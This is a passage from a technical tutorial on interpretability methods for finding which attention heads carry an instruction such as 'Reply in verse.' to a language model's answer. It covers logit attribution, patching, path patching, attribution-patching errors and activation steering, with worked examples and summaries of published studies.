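Length treats every direction in the residual stream as equally important, but a long vector may carry grammar or position and have nothing to do with verse. Length also leaves out the normalisation that follows. The residual stream usually grows from layer to layer, so a vector of length 1 makes up a larger part of the stream in an early layer than in a late one.

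### The effect on a choice between two words

Direct logit attribution measures how far the vector pushes the model towards one output word rather than another. Each word in the vocabulary has a vector u in the model's output matrix, and the word's logit is the dot product of u with the normalised residual stream. For the earlier choice between "O" (verse) and "Time" (prose) as the first word, the suffix's direct effect is

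c_S(t) · (u_O − u_Time) / σ

where σ is the final normalisation's divisor in the actual run, and u includes that normalisation's learned weights. Call u_O − u_Time the verse-minus-prose direction.

In the earlier two-head example, head A gave 0.20 of its attention to the suffix and head B gave 0.40. Suppose that, per unit of attention, the suffix vectors have length 5 in head A and 6 in head B, and that their projections onto the verse-minus-prose direction, after division by σ, are 3.0 in head A and 0.2 in head B. All these figures are illustrative.

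| | Attention to suffix | Length of suffix part | Effect on "O" minus "Time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.20 | 0.20 × 5 = 1.0 | 0.20 × 3.0 = 0.60 |
| Head B | 0.40 | 0.40 × 6 = 2.4 | 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.08 |

Head B scores higher on attention and length, but head A adds over seven times as much to the logit difference between "O" and "Time". Head A's 0.60 multiplies the odds of "O" over "Time" by about 1.8, while head B's 0.08 multiplies them by less than 1.1.

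The analyst should repeat the calculation with "Reply in prose." A head that adds 0.60 in both runs raises "O" under either instruction and does not carry the attribute. Averaging over several likely openings is also safer than relying on "O" and "Time" alone.

The projection has a sign, unlike length, so it shows whether a head raises or lowers a word's logit. Ferrando and colleagues studied sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the next word should be "Evelyn". In the last layers of GPT-2 Small, some heads attend to the correct name and raise its logit, while others attend to the same name and lower it. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a similar case in a model that places digits in a grid. One head attends to the digits already placed in a group of columns, lowers the logit of any digit already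 present in a column, and raises the logits of missing digits. A head with high attention to "verse" could likewise push the answer away from verse.

Some evidence from translation suggests that projection is also the more accurate measure. Ferrando and colleagues used several scores to match German words with their English translations, then compared the results with human matches for 508 sentence pairs. In the best layer of a small translation model, the error rate was 48.6% with attention weights, 41.4% with vector length and 26.0% with contributions to the logit of the translated word. These gaps are large, though agreement with human word matching doesn't prove that a score describes the model's computation.

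Treating the divisor σ as fixed can cause large errors, because removing a head's output also changes the size of the residual stream, which rescales everything else in it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared direct logit attribution with the true direct effect. They measured the true effect by subtracting each head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the normalisation. On 1,000 texts in GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average true effect. In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without this normalisation, the error was zero.

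These errors concern the logit of a single word, and a difference between two logits probably suffers less. Let a be the attributed effect, s the model's full score, and ε the proportion by which the rest of the stream is scaled up when the head's output is removed. Then

true effect = a − ε(s − a)

For head A, a is 0.60. If ε is 0.01 and the full logit difference s is 2, the true effect is 0.59. If s is instead a single logit of −30, the true effect is 0.91. The error grows with the size of s, which is usually much smaller for a logit difference than for a single logit. Calculating the true direct effect takes little compute, so an analyst can check the leading heads.

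### The suffix's share of the layer's total

A head's contribution can also be measured against everything else that enters the residual stream at the same point. Suppose a layer's result y is the sum of the stream before the layer and the vectors copied by its heads. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, give each vector z in the sum a proximity to the result:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

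Here ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Each part's share is its proximity divided by the total of the proximities. For example, suppose the suffix's part is (1, 0), the existing stream is (3, 3) and another head's output is (0, −1), so that y = (4, 2). The proximities are 1, 4 and 0, and the shares are 0.2, 0.8 and 0. The other head's share is 0 even though it removed a third of the stream's second entry, so this measure can miss a head that suppresses something.

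The method builds a route by starting at the final position and working down through the layers, keeping only connections above a chosen share, such as 0.04. The route can pass through intermediate positions, such as from the answer position to the marker before the reply and from there to "verse". The method needs one run of the model and no matched prompts. Ferrando and Voita report that it takes 5 seconds for a batch of 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated method based on patching.

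In GPT-2 Small, the routes contained the heads that earlier patching studies had found for the names task, along with others that are active on almost any text. Ferrando and Voita removed these general-purpose heads by subtracting the results for a contrasting prompt. *The Same But Different* (2024), which uses both methods to compare how models process different languages, also reports that information flow routes tend to include more generic components and produce larger circuits. Matched prompts are therefore still useful, and in the running example they show how much a head's share changes between "Reply in verse." and "Reply in prose."

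The full stop that ends the suffix could be either a relay or an attention sink. In Llama 2 7B, Ferrando and Voita found an unusual cluster of 826 tokens at which nearly every middle layer added almost nothing. Of these, 823 were the first full stop in a text, and these positions functioned much like the start-of-text marker for later tokens. The first full stop in "What is time? Reply in verse." is the one that ends the suffix, so in that model it is more likely to be a sink than a relay, unless an earlier part of the prompt contains a full stop.

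ALTI-Logit, the method from Ferrando and colleagues, first computes how much each position adds to a word's logit in each layer. It then divides that amount among the original input tokens, using proximity shares multiplied across the earlier layers. Suppose the marker before the reply adds 2.0 to the verse score, and 30% of the marker's vector came from "verse". ALTI-Logit assigns 0.6 of the 2.0 to "verse", whereas plain direct logit attribution assigns all of it to the marker.

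Tracing back in this way helps most over long distances. On GPT-2 Small, Ferrando and colleagues checked how highly each method ranked the word that determines the correct grammatical form, with 1 as the best possible score. When that word came about 16 tokens before the prediction, ALTI-Logit scored 0.57 and the version without tracing scored 0.45. When it was the previous word, ALTI-Logit scored 0.65 and the version without tracing scored 0.74. A suffix is close to the first word of the answer and far from the fiftieth, so it makes sense to use both methods.

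Results also depend on the model. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on about 29,000 sentences, where each method had to find the subject of a verb. ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 on GPT-2 Small and 0.62 on Llama 3.2 1B. AttnLRP, which traces the logit backwards through the whole network, scored 0.63 on GPT-2 Small and 0.81 on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking reversed.

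ALTI-Logit and information flow routes treat attention weights as constants, while AttnLRP also assigns credit to queries and keys. If a head attends to the last line break only because the word "verse" has altered its query, methods that treat the weights as constants give all the credit to the line break. Direct logit attribution by source token has the same limitation.

### Head Pursuit: ranking heads by the words they write

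The scores so far start from the suffix, but one can also start from the attribute and look for heads whose outputs resemble words associated with it. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) collect a head's outputs on many prompts and try to rebuild them from a few vocabulary directions, the same u vectors that produce the logits.

The algorithm picks the direction that best matches the outputs across all prompts. It fits the outputs using that direction, subtracts the fit, and picks the next direction that best matches what remains. After each choice, it refits all the chosen directions together. In Mistral 7B, one head's top five words were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February".

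To find heads for an attribute, Basile and colleagues restrict the fit to the directions of words on a list relevant to that attribute, and typically run 50 rounds. They then rank heads by the share of variance in their outputs that the fit explains, so a head can score highly without strongly favouring any single word. The Logit Lens, an older technique that reads internal vectors as if they were final ones, amounts to one round on one example.

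They then tested the top heads by multiplying their outputs by −1. This is harsher than removing the heads because it changes the residual stream by twice each head's output. As a control, they inverted ten random sets of other heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the top set. Matching the layers matters because damage to some layers may do more harm regardless of which heads are inverted.

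On a quiz dataset in which just over 6% of answers are countries, inverting 8 of Mistral's 1,024 heads noticeably reduced performance on the country questions. Performance on other questions fell more slowly as more heads were inverted, and inverting random heads had no significant effect. Inverting heads chosen with the Logit Lens reduced performance equally on both kinds of question, so those heads mattered for answering questions in general.

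For toxicity, Basile and colleagues chose heads using offensive words from the model's replies to two sets of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET). The table shows how many replies a classifier judged toxic, relative to the unedited model.

| Heads inverted | RTP: Head Pursuit | RTP: Logit Lens | RTP: random | TET: Head Pursuit | TET: Logit Lens | TET: random |
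|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

The advantage over random heads is clear, but the advantage over the Logit Lens is modest, and there is none with 8 heads on TET. A second measure was the frequency of offensive words that were not used to choose the heads. With 8 heads, their frequency fell by 20% on TET but did not fall on RTP. With 32 heads, it fell by 44% on TET and 28% on RTP.

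Head Pursuit shows that a small set of heads can strongly affect an attribute of the answer. It does not show that those heads take information from the suffix, because the ranking ignores source tokens. The ranking also depends on a word list, which is a problem for style because verse consists largely of rhythm, rhyme and line breaks, which can't be listed the way countries can. For the running example, the method would work best as a second filter on heads whose suffix part already projects onto the verse-minus-prose direction.

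### Queries, keys and values

When a head's contribution changes between the verse and prose runs, the cause may be where it reads, what it copies or both. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, divide the change among queries, keys and values. They recompute the head with each of the eight possible mixtures, taking some of the three from one run and the rest from the other, and measure how far each output points towards the target answer. Each part then receives its Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages the effect of adding a part over every order in which the parts could be added. For values, the result is

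φ_V = ⅓[f(V) − f(none)] + ⅙[f(QV) − f(Q)] + ⅙[f(KV) − f(K)] + ⅓[f(QKV) − f(QK)]

where f(QV), for instance, is the score with queries and values from the verse run and keys from the prose run.

Suppose head A scores 0 when its queries, keys and values all come from the prose run. Using values from the verse run raises the score to 0.40, using keys from the verse run raises it to 0.10, and using both raises it to 0.60. Changing the queries makes no difference. The values then account for 0.45 of the increase, the keys for 0.15 and the queries for 0. The attention map depends only on queries and keys, so comparing maps would capture a quarter of the change in this illustration.

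On the names task in GPT-2 Small, the scores of the heads that copy the correct name to the output were due mainly to queries, while the scores of the heads that redirect those copying heads were due mainly to keys. These results come from the final token position only.

Saurez and colleagues also looked for heads that respond to instructions such as "Answer with joy". They projected head outputs onto directions derived from the instructions, then steered 25 heads of Llama 3.2 1B along those directions. On average, a classifier recognised the intended emotion in 69.8% of the steered answers, compared with 53.1% when the model was only given the instruction. For anger, however, recognition fell from 55.1% with the instruction to 24.5% with steering. Because the comparison is with prompting, it doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right heads from the benefit of choosing the right directions.

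### Effects that pass through later layers

All the direct scores assume that what a head writes reaches the end of the model unchanged. In the four-layer model studied in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023), six of the eight heads in a later layer together erased about 91% of what one first-layer head had written. Most of the erasure stopped when the later heads could no longer read that head's output. Direct logit attribution would still count the early head's full original contribution and assign the opposite amount to the heads that erased it.

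A head with a direct score of zero can also have a large effect on the answer. Suppose head C works in an early layer at the answer position, and its output is at right angles to the verse-minus-prose direction. That output enters head A's query and raises head A's attention to the suffix from 0.05 to 0.20. Without head C, head A would contribute 0.05 × 3.0 = 0.15 instead of 0.60. Head C is therefore responsible for 0.45 of the effect, but direct logit attribution assigns all of that 0.45 to head A.

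Saurez and colleagues try to recover such effects by passing each head's importance back to the components that feed its queries, keys and values. On three standard tasks, their method performed close to gradient-based methods, though usually somewhat worse than the better one. But it leaves out layer normalisation and earlier token positions, so it cannot trace influence that passes through the marker before the reply.

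Later layers may also compensate for a missing head. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) replaces a head's output with its output on another text, then compares the loss of the head's direct effect with the actual change in the correct word's logit. The logit often changes by less than this loss because later components adjust their contributions. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines this on the names task in GPT-2 Small. Removing three heads that copy the correct name changed the direct effects of all later heads, and two heads that normally lower that name's logit accounted for 39% of the compensation. A direct score of 0.60 for head A therefore does not mean that removing it would lower the answer's score by 0.60.

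Logit attribution also misses some of the suffix's influence that passes through feed-forward blocks. Ferrando and colleagues found a single unit in a GPT-2 feed-forward block that raises the logits of singular verbs when the subject is singular. The subject is often many words back, so attention heads must have carried its number to the position where the model predicts the verb. ALTI-Logit nevertheless attributes the gain in the logit to the feed-forward block and traces it no further. Similarly, a head may copy "verse" to the answer position without raising the logit of any particular word, and a later block may then use that information to raise the logit of "O". Direct logit attribution would not credit that increase to the head or to the suffix it read.

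## Testing heads by patching and removing them

The scores in the last section come from a single undisturbed run, so they miss effects that pass through later heads and feed-forward blocks. Experiments on the heads can measure those effects. The analyst changes a value inside the model, lets everything after it recompute, and measures how the answer's score changes. For style, the analyst should use the whole-answer score, which compares a fixed verse answer with a fixed prose answer.

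### Blocking attention to the suffix

The narrowest test, attention-edge knockout, blocks chosen cells of a head's attention map. The analyst runs the verse prompt with the fixed answers and adds −∞ to the head's attention scores for the suffix tokens, in every row that predicts an answer token. The softmax gives those tokens a weight of zero, as under the causal mask. If the verse score falls more than in control runs, the answer depended partly on this head attending directly to the suffix.

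In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) proposed the method for factual prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They stopped the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in every head across a window of 9 layers in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35 to 45%, in earlier layers. Blocking every head shows at which layers information reaches the last position, but not which head carries it. Testing particular heads requires blocking them alone, as *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) does in a model that handles images as well as text.

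Blocking the suffix also raises the weights on the remaining tokens, because the softmax redistributes the freed attention among them. In the earlier example, head A's weights were 0.70 on the first token, 0.10 on the question and 0.20 on the suffix. With the suffix blocked, the first two become 0.875 and 0.125, so most of the freed attention goes to the first token, which is the sink, and adds almost nothing to the head's output. Head B's weights were 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40. Its weight on the question rises to 0.92, and the answer may change because head B now copies more of the question. Subtracting the suffix's part, c_S(t), from the head's output avoids this problem because it leaves the other weights unchanged. If the two methods give different results, the redistribution is probably responsible.

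Control edges also help. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks other kinds of edges in the same layers. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) looks for heads that link an item to a cultural identity. It also blocks the link between the item and an unrelated identity, which should have no effect. In the running example, the analyst could block the same number of question tokens.

When comparing models, it is safer to report the effect as an absolute change than as a percentage. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports the percentage change in the answer's average log-probability per token, so a drop of 0.1 is a 5% change for a model that started at −2.0 but 20% for one that started at −0.5. The paper also warns that the result depends on the prompt and on the window of layers chosen.

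If blocking changes nothing, the head may still matter. Another head may attend to the same word, or a template token may already carry information from it. Blocking the template tokens' attention to the suffix as well would test the second possibility.

### Removing a whole head

Head removal replaces a head's entire output with a fixed vector, usually zero or the head's average output over a set of prompts. Say a head adds 0.60 to the verse score after "Reply in verse." and 0.50 after "Reply in prose." Replacing its output with zero in the verse run takes away the full 0.60, although only 0.10 of that has anything to do with the instruction. Replacing it with the average over both kinds of prompt leaves 0.55 in place and takes away 0.05. (These figures are illustrative and ignore any reaction in later layers.)

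Replacing a head's output with its mean tests the head's effect on the attribute more directly than replacing it with zero, provided that the average covers verse and prose prompts equally. An average over verse prompts alone would restore the verse information. The head may never output zero on real text, so replacing its output with zero can worsen the answer simply because later layers receive an unfamiliar input. For a head that attends mostly to the attention sink, the two methods give nearly the same result, since its usual output is already close to zero. The mean may also be a vector that no prompt produces, because it combines verse and prose outputs.

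If removing a head makes the answer much less probable, the model relied on that head, but possibly only for grammar or punctuation. Repeating the removal with the neutral suffix, "Reply in words.", helps to check this. If ordinary answers become less probable by a similar amount, the head's role is general and not specific to the suffix being traced. Removal does not show where the head got its content.

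### Patching a head's output from the contrasting prompt

Activation patching replaces a head's output in one run with its output from another. The analyst runs the verse prompt and stores the head's output at every position, then runs the prose prompt with the same fixed answers and overwrites the head's output with the stored values. The two prompts must line up token by token. Patching leaves in place whatever the head contributes equally in both runs, so the 0.50 in the example above no longer distorts the result.

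Patching works in two directions. Putting the verse output into the prose run tests whether the head is sufficient to move the answer towards verse. Putting the prose output into the verse run tests whether it is necessary for keeping the answer in verse. *HydraHead* (2026) uses this second direction and treats a head as dispensable if the change is negligible. That conclusion can be wrong when heads share a job. Suppose a later feed-forward block combines the outputs of two heads in one of two ways:

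| The later block needs | Verse output of one head put into the prose run | Prose output of one head put into the verse run |
|---|---|---|
| "verse" from either head | Answer changes to verse | Answer stays in verse |
| "verse" from both heads | Answer stays in prose | Answer changes to prose |

In the first row, each head is sufficient and neither is necessary, so a necessity test alone would miss both, even though replacing the two together would turn the answer into prose. In the second row, each head is necessary and neither is sufficient. Real effects are matters of degree, but these cases show why it is worth patching in both directions. A head is also sufficient only in combination with the rest of the run, because the prose prompt still supplies the question and some instruction about form.

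An output patch does not separate where the head reads from what it copies, which requires swapping the attention map alone.

### Path patching

An ordinary patch measures a head's total effect by every path. Path patching measures the effect of one head (the sender) on a particular later component (the receiver). Take head C from the last section, which has no direct effect on the choice between "O" and "Time" but raises head A's attention to the suffix by changing its query. Following the method in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the analyst would:

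1. Run both prompts and store every head's output.
2. Run the verse prompt again with head C's output from the prose run, holding all other heads at their verse outputs, and record the query that head A would now compute.
3. Run the verse prompt once more with only head A's query replaced by the recorded one, and measure the score.

With the earlier figures, the path from head C to head A's query contributes 0.45. Using the end of the residual stream as the receiver isolates the part of head C's effect that does not pass through other heads. Because the feed-forward blocks are recomputed in step 2, this part includes effects that pass through them, which direct logit attribution would miss.

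The same technique can test a claim about many paths at once. Using a model with two layers of eight heads, *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) first tests the hypothesis that paths through two heads, both apparently involved in continuing repeated text, do not matter. Patching those paths changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token, so the hypothesis was false.

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about half a million pairs of heads in different layers, and each receiving head has a query, keys and values to test. Path patching is therefore practical only after another method has produced a short list of heads.

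### Attribution patching and its errors

Even ordinary activation patching is expensive, because it needs a separate run for each head. With 1,024 heads and 100 prompt pairs, that makes 102,400 patched runs in each direction. Attribution patching estimates all the effects for a pair from two forward runs and one backward run. For a patch from the verse run into the prose run, the estimate for a head is

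estimated effect = g · (z_verse − z_prose)

where z is the head's output and g is the gradient of the score with respect to that output in the prose run. This is a first-order estimate, which assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate as the output moves from one value to the other.

The linear assumption fails badly for attention. Suppose a later head gives "verse" a weight of 0.01, and a patch would raise its attention score by 5. The gradient predicts a new weight of about 0.06, but recomputing the softmax gives 0.60. *AtP* (2024) traces many false negatives to this kind of saturation, where the weight hardly responds to small changes in the score. For a patch to a head's query or key, the paper's fix is to recompute that head's softmax exactly and use the linear estimate only for the rest of the model.

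Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and little from curvature at the patched component. Writing δ for the change in output and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the score, they show that

true effect − estimated effect = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

Across 14 combinations of model and task, attribution patching's error on the five components with the largest true effects was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In the names task on GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, while activation patching ranked it 7th.

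Adding the missing second-order term often helps. For the names task on Llama 3.1 8B, the error fell from 20% to 8%, and to 4% when Zhang and Wang split the correction into five smaller steps. For factual recall on the same model, the error fell only from 53% to 49%, even with five steps. On Pythia 410M, a single correction overshot and raised the error on the names task from 22% to 47%.

They also propose a warning score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the estimate. In Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose error exceeded 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. For someone studying a single suffix in a single model, running real activation patching on the top hundred heads is probably simpler, and would still have included the head that had dropped to 27th.

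Other results vary so much that the estimate needs checking in each new model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the method to connections between components. The estimated effects explained only 27% of the variance in the effects measured by patching and were about twice as large. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and real effects in one robot-control model (r = 0.089). For one type of change to the input, the estimate was strongly positive while the real effect was negative.

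### Generative Causal Mediation

In February 2026, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, applied these tests to attributes that run through a whole answer. Their three models were SOLAR 10.7B, OLMo 2 13B and Qwen1.5 14B. They had three tasks, each with 50 pairs of prompts that differed at one token position:

- Refusal induction: instructions to plant a flower, or to plant a bomb. The aim was to make the model refuse harmless requests.
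- Sycophancy reduction: a request to critique a haiku that the user says they love, or hate. The aim was to get criticism even when the user loves it.
- Verse style: an instruction to respond in prose, or in verse, followed by a question such as "What is truth?" The aim was to get verse from the prose prompt.

Each model first answered every prompt, always picking its most probable next token, which gave pairs of 128-token answers. The researchers then patched one head at a time and scored it by its indirect effect (IE). For the verse task this is

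IE = log P(verse answer | prose prompt, z ← z_verse) − log P(prose answer | prose prompt, z ← z_verse)

where z ← z_verse means that the head's output on the prose prompt has been overwritten with its output on the verse prompt. The formula does not subtract the score of the unpatched run, so a head with no effect gets whatever the model scored to begin with, usually a large negative number. This doesn't affect the ranking, because the starting score is the same for every head. The answers are equally long, so the score needs no correction for length.

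They compared five ways of ranking heads: activation patching, attribution patching, knockouts, linear probes and random choice. Their printed formula for attribution patching subtracts the two outputs in the opposite order from the one given above, so copying it as printed would reverse the ranking. For knockouts, they replaced a head's output with zero in the prose run. For probes, they trained a classifier on each head's output at the end of a prompt and answer, and ranked heads by how well the classifier recognised the attribute. The answer already exists at that point, so a head can rank highly merely because its output reflects that the text was verse.

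The researchers tested each ranking by steering, which meant changing the outputs of the top-ranked heads while the model answered. Difference-in-means steering adds the average gap between a head's outputs on the two kinds of prompt. Mean steering replaces the output with the average from the contrasting prompts. ReFT trains an edit to produce the desired answers. The researchers tried 12 fractions of heads, from 1% to all of them, and 10 steering strengths. Llama 3.1 70B judged the answers, and an answer counted as a success only if it got top marks for the attribute, relevance and fluency.

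Averaged over all models, tasks, methods and settings, success was 0.40 for heads chosen by either activation patching or attribution patching, 0.34 for heads chosen by probes, 0.27 for random heads and 0.26 for heads chosen by knockouts. These averages include settings with no real chance of working, such as steering every head at ten times the normal strength. The best settings did far better, with difference-in-means steering of 8 or 9% of heads reaching 94 to 96% success on verse in each model.

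The equal scores of the two patching methods suggest that, for choosing heads to steer, the errors of attribution patching matter little. Both beat probes and random choice in a statistical test over 3,240 settings, though these share three models and 50 pairs per task, so they are far from independent. The averages for verse are less tidy:

| Model and steering method | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Knockouts | Probes | Random |
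|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, difference in means | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| OLMo, difference in means | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| SOLAR, difference in means | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Qwen, mean steering | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| OLMo, mean steering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| SOLAR, mean steering | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

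Choosing heads by patching clearly worked best with difference-in-means steering, except in Qwen, where knockouts worked best. With mean steering, probes did much better than patching in two of the three models. Which heads are best therefore depends partly on the steering method.

Knockouts may have performed poorly overall because they remove heads from the prose run, which contains no verse information. They can therefore only find heads whose removal makes prose less likely, and the model may need some of those heads to write anything at all.

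The researchers measured these success rates on the same prompts they used to choose heads and build steering vectors. On other datasets, success ranged from 40 to 80% for refusal and 20 to 80% for verse, depending on the model. It was only 10 to 30% for sycophancy, which had been the easiest task on the original prompts. The sycophancy vectors may have captured something about haiku, or about the words "love" and "hate", rather than flattery in general.

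The verse instruction was in a system message before the question, so the question's tokens could take in information from it and pass it on to later tokens. In a prompt like "What is time? Reply in verse.", the instruction comes after the question, so the question's tokens cannot do this. The method also applies to suffixes, but it may find different heads.

### From successful steering to location

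Even if steering a set of heads produces verse, the instruction may not normally travel through them. In the same experiments, difference-in-means steering of a random 3% of Qwen's heads, at ten times the normal strength, produced criticism of the haiku on every prompt. If steering almost any small set of heads works, success is little evidence of which heads the model uses.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe verse as much more localised than sycophancy, and most random sets of heads did fail to produce it. But in Qwen, a random 6% of heads produced verse on 98% of prompts at the highest strength, while the random 4% and 5% sets never succeeded at any strength. A baseline therefore needs more than one random set.

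Steering all heads at normal strength sometimes worked as well as steering only selected heads. In Qwen, it matched the success rate of the best selected sets on refusal prompts (94%) and sycophancy prompts (100%), and came close on verse prompts (94% compared with 96%). But doubling the strength cut its success rate on refusal prompts from 94% to 6%.

All heads write to the same residual stream, so a vector that favours verse can have an effect from many heads, including ones that never carry the instruction in an ordinary run. A strong intervention may also open a route the model doesn't normally use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) studies swaps along a learned direction in a model's internal state. When it swapped the whole state between two runs, 90% of the effect remained when the attention weights were frozen. Swaps along the learned direction also produced effects outside the expected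 route, largely by changing attention weights. The paper explains that a small weight w becomes large only after its attention score rises by about log(1/w), or 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. A learned direction can raise the score that far where an ordinary patch doesn't. Steering at ten times normal strength could plausibly do the same, but the verse experiments did not test this.

Successful steering shows that the chosen heads can control the attribute, which is enough for someone who only wants verse. Showing that the heads normally carry the instruction requires evidence from the values they produce on ordinary prompts. If they do carry it, patching in a head's output from the contrasting prompt should change the answer, and blocking that head's attention to the suffix in the verse run should weaken the verse.

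### Redundancy and self-repair

A removal that has little effect is just as easy to misread, because redundancy or self-repair can make an important head look useless. Redundancy means several heads already carry the same information in the intact model, so losing one makes little difference. Self-repair is the compensation described earlier, in which later layers make up part of the loss.

Suppose head A adds 0.60 to the verse score and head D, in a later layer, adds 0.10. When the analyst removes head A, head D's contribution rises to 0.50, so the score falls by only 0.20. Removing head D alone lowers the score by 0.10. Removing both lowers it by 0.70, more than the 0.30 sum of the separate drops. To distinguish repair from redundancy, the analyst can remove head A while holding head D at its original output. The score would then fall by the full 0.60, which identifies head D's reaction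 as the repair.

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned models to report whether someone had added a steering vector to their residual stream. In Gemma 2 9B, they then removed the five most important heads in each layer after the injection, one layer at a time. No removal changed the detection rate by as much as 3%.

Attention was still essential, as Fonseca Rivera and Africa showed by freezing attention outputs at their values from an unsteered run, over more and more layers. For a vector representing anger, the probability of reporting a detection was 0.72 with nothing frozen, 0.54 with layers 29 and 30 frozen, 0.48 with layers 29 to 37, and 0.39 with layers 29 to 41. Without steering it was 0.35. They see the head-removal results as consistent with self-repair, but simple redundancy would explain them too, because removing heads in one layer leaves a dozen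 other layers to do the same job. Detecting an injected vector is also a different task from following a suffix. The experiment is mainly a reason not to conclude from the small effects of single removals that attention plays no part.

### A testing procedure

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* has a good design to copy. It patches all 1,152 heads one at a time on a first set of prompt pairs, then patches the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads together on a second set, and finally runs the chosen group once on a third set. Adapted to the running example, with safeguards for the problems above, the procedure would be:

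1. Split the questions into three sets before looking at any results. The third should include questions of a different kind, since steering transferred poorly to new datasets.
2. On the first set, rank all heads by attribution patching with the whole-answer score, then run activation patching in both directions on the top hundred. Also patch a few dozen heads from lower down, to estimate how many the ranking has missed.
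3. On the second set, patch groups of increasing size. Keep the smallest group that produces most of the effect of patching every head.
4. With that group, block attention to the suffix in the verse run, and separately replace the outputs with their mean over verse and prose prompts. Compare the joint effects with the sums of the single-head effects.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with 100 random groups that have the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen group. If the chosen group beats all of them, the chance of that happening by luck is about 1 in 101.
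6. Run the final group and its random controls once on the third set. Measure ordinary answers after the neutral suffix as well, to check for general damage.

The hundred repetitions in step 5 follow *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, which repeated its knockout 100 times to see how large an effect chance alone would produce.

If patching the group changes the answer to verse but blocking its attention to the suffix has no effect, the heads probably receive the instruction through other tokens, or other heads can replace them. If blocking every head's attention to the suffix weakens the verse but blocking only the group's does not, the group is incomplete. Path patching between the few remaining candidates can then show which heads feed the others.

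## Routes by which instructions have been found to reach the answer

Researchers have used patching and blocking to trace instructions through models, but they have rarely studied instructions at the end of a prompt. Studies of tasks other than verse give some idea of how many heads carry an instruction and where its content collects before the answer begins.

### Function vectors for instructions

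A prompt can ask for the opposite of a word with an instruction, such as "Create an opposing term", or with a series of examples that pair words with their opposites. To find out whether the same heads handle both, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared function vectors, which condense a task into one vector built from a few heads. For instructions, they extracted the vector in four steps:

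1. Collect prompts made of an instruction and a query that the model answers correctly. Average each head's output at the last token over 100 of them.
2. Replace the instruction with uninformative text of similar length and probability: random tokens, a piece of Wikipedia, or the instruction for a different task.
3. In these prompts, overwrite one head's output at the last token with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer's first token rises.
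4. Average the rises over all tasks, pick the 20 heads with the largest, and add up their average outputs for the task in question.

If ā_h is head h's average output on a task, the score in step 3 and the function vector v are

effect of h = P(right token | ā_h patched in) − P(right token | no patch)

v = Σ ā_h, over the 20 chosen heads

Davidson and colleagues then added v to the residual stream a third of the way through the model, on prompts with no instruction. Across about 50 simple tasks, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. With written instructions, the instruction-tuned Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters reached 83% and 85%, so the vector restores much, but not all, of an instruction's effect.

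When examples conveyed the task, the uninformative prompts contained the same examples with their answers shuffled. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples shared 7 heads in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B, both before and after instruction tuning. Two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average, so the overlap is not due to chance, but most of the heads differ.

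Instructions also had more diffuse effects than examples did. In these four models, a top-20 head for examples raised the probability of the right token by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points on average, while a top-20 head for instructions raised it by 0.3 to 0.7. The gap narrows as more heads are included. The average effect was 2.7 to 6.5 times as large for examples as for instructions among the top 10 heads, and 1.8 to 3.4 times as large among the top 100. These sizes are not strictly comparable, because the two kinds of uninformative prompt differ. Even so, patching single heads after "Reply in verse." will probably have small effects, so it makes sense to move on to groups of heads early.

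### What collects at the end of the instruction

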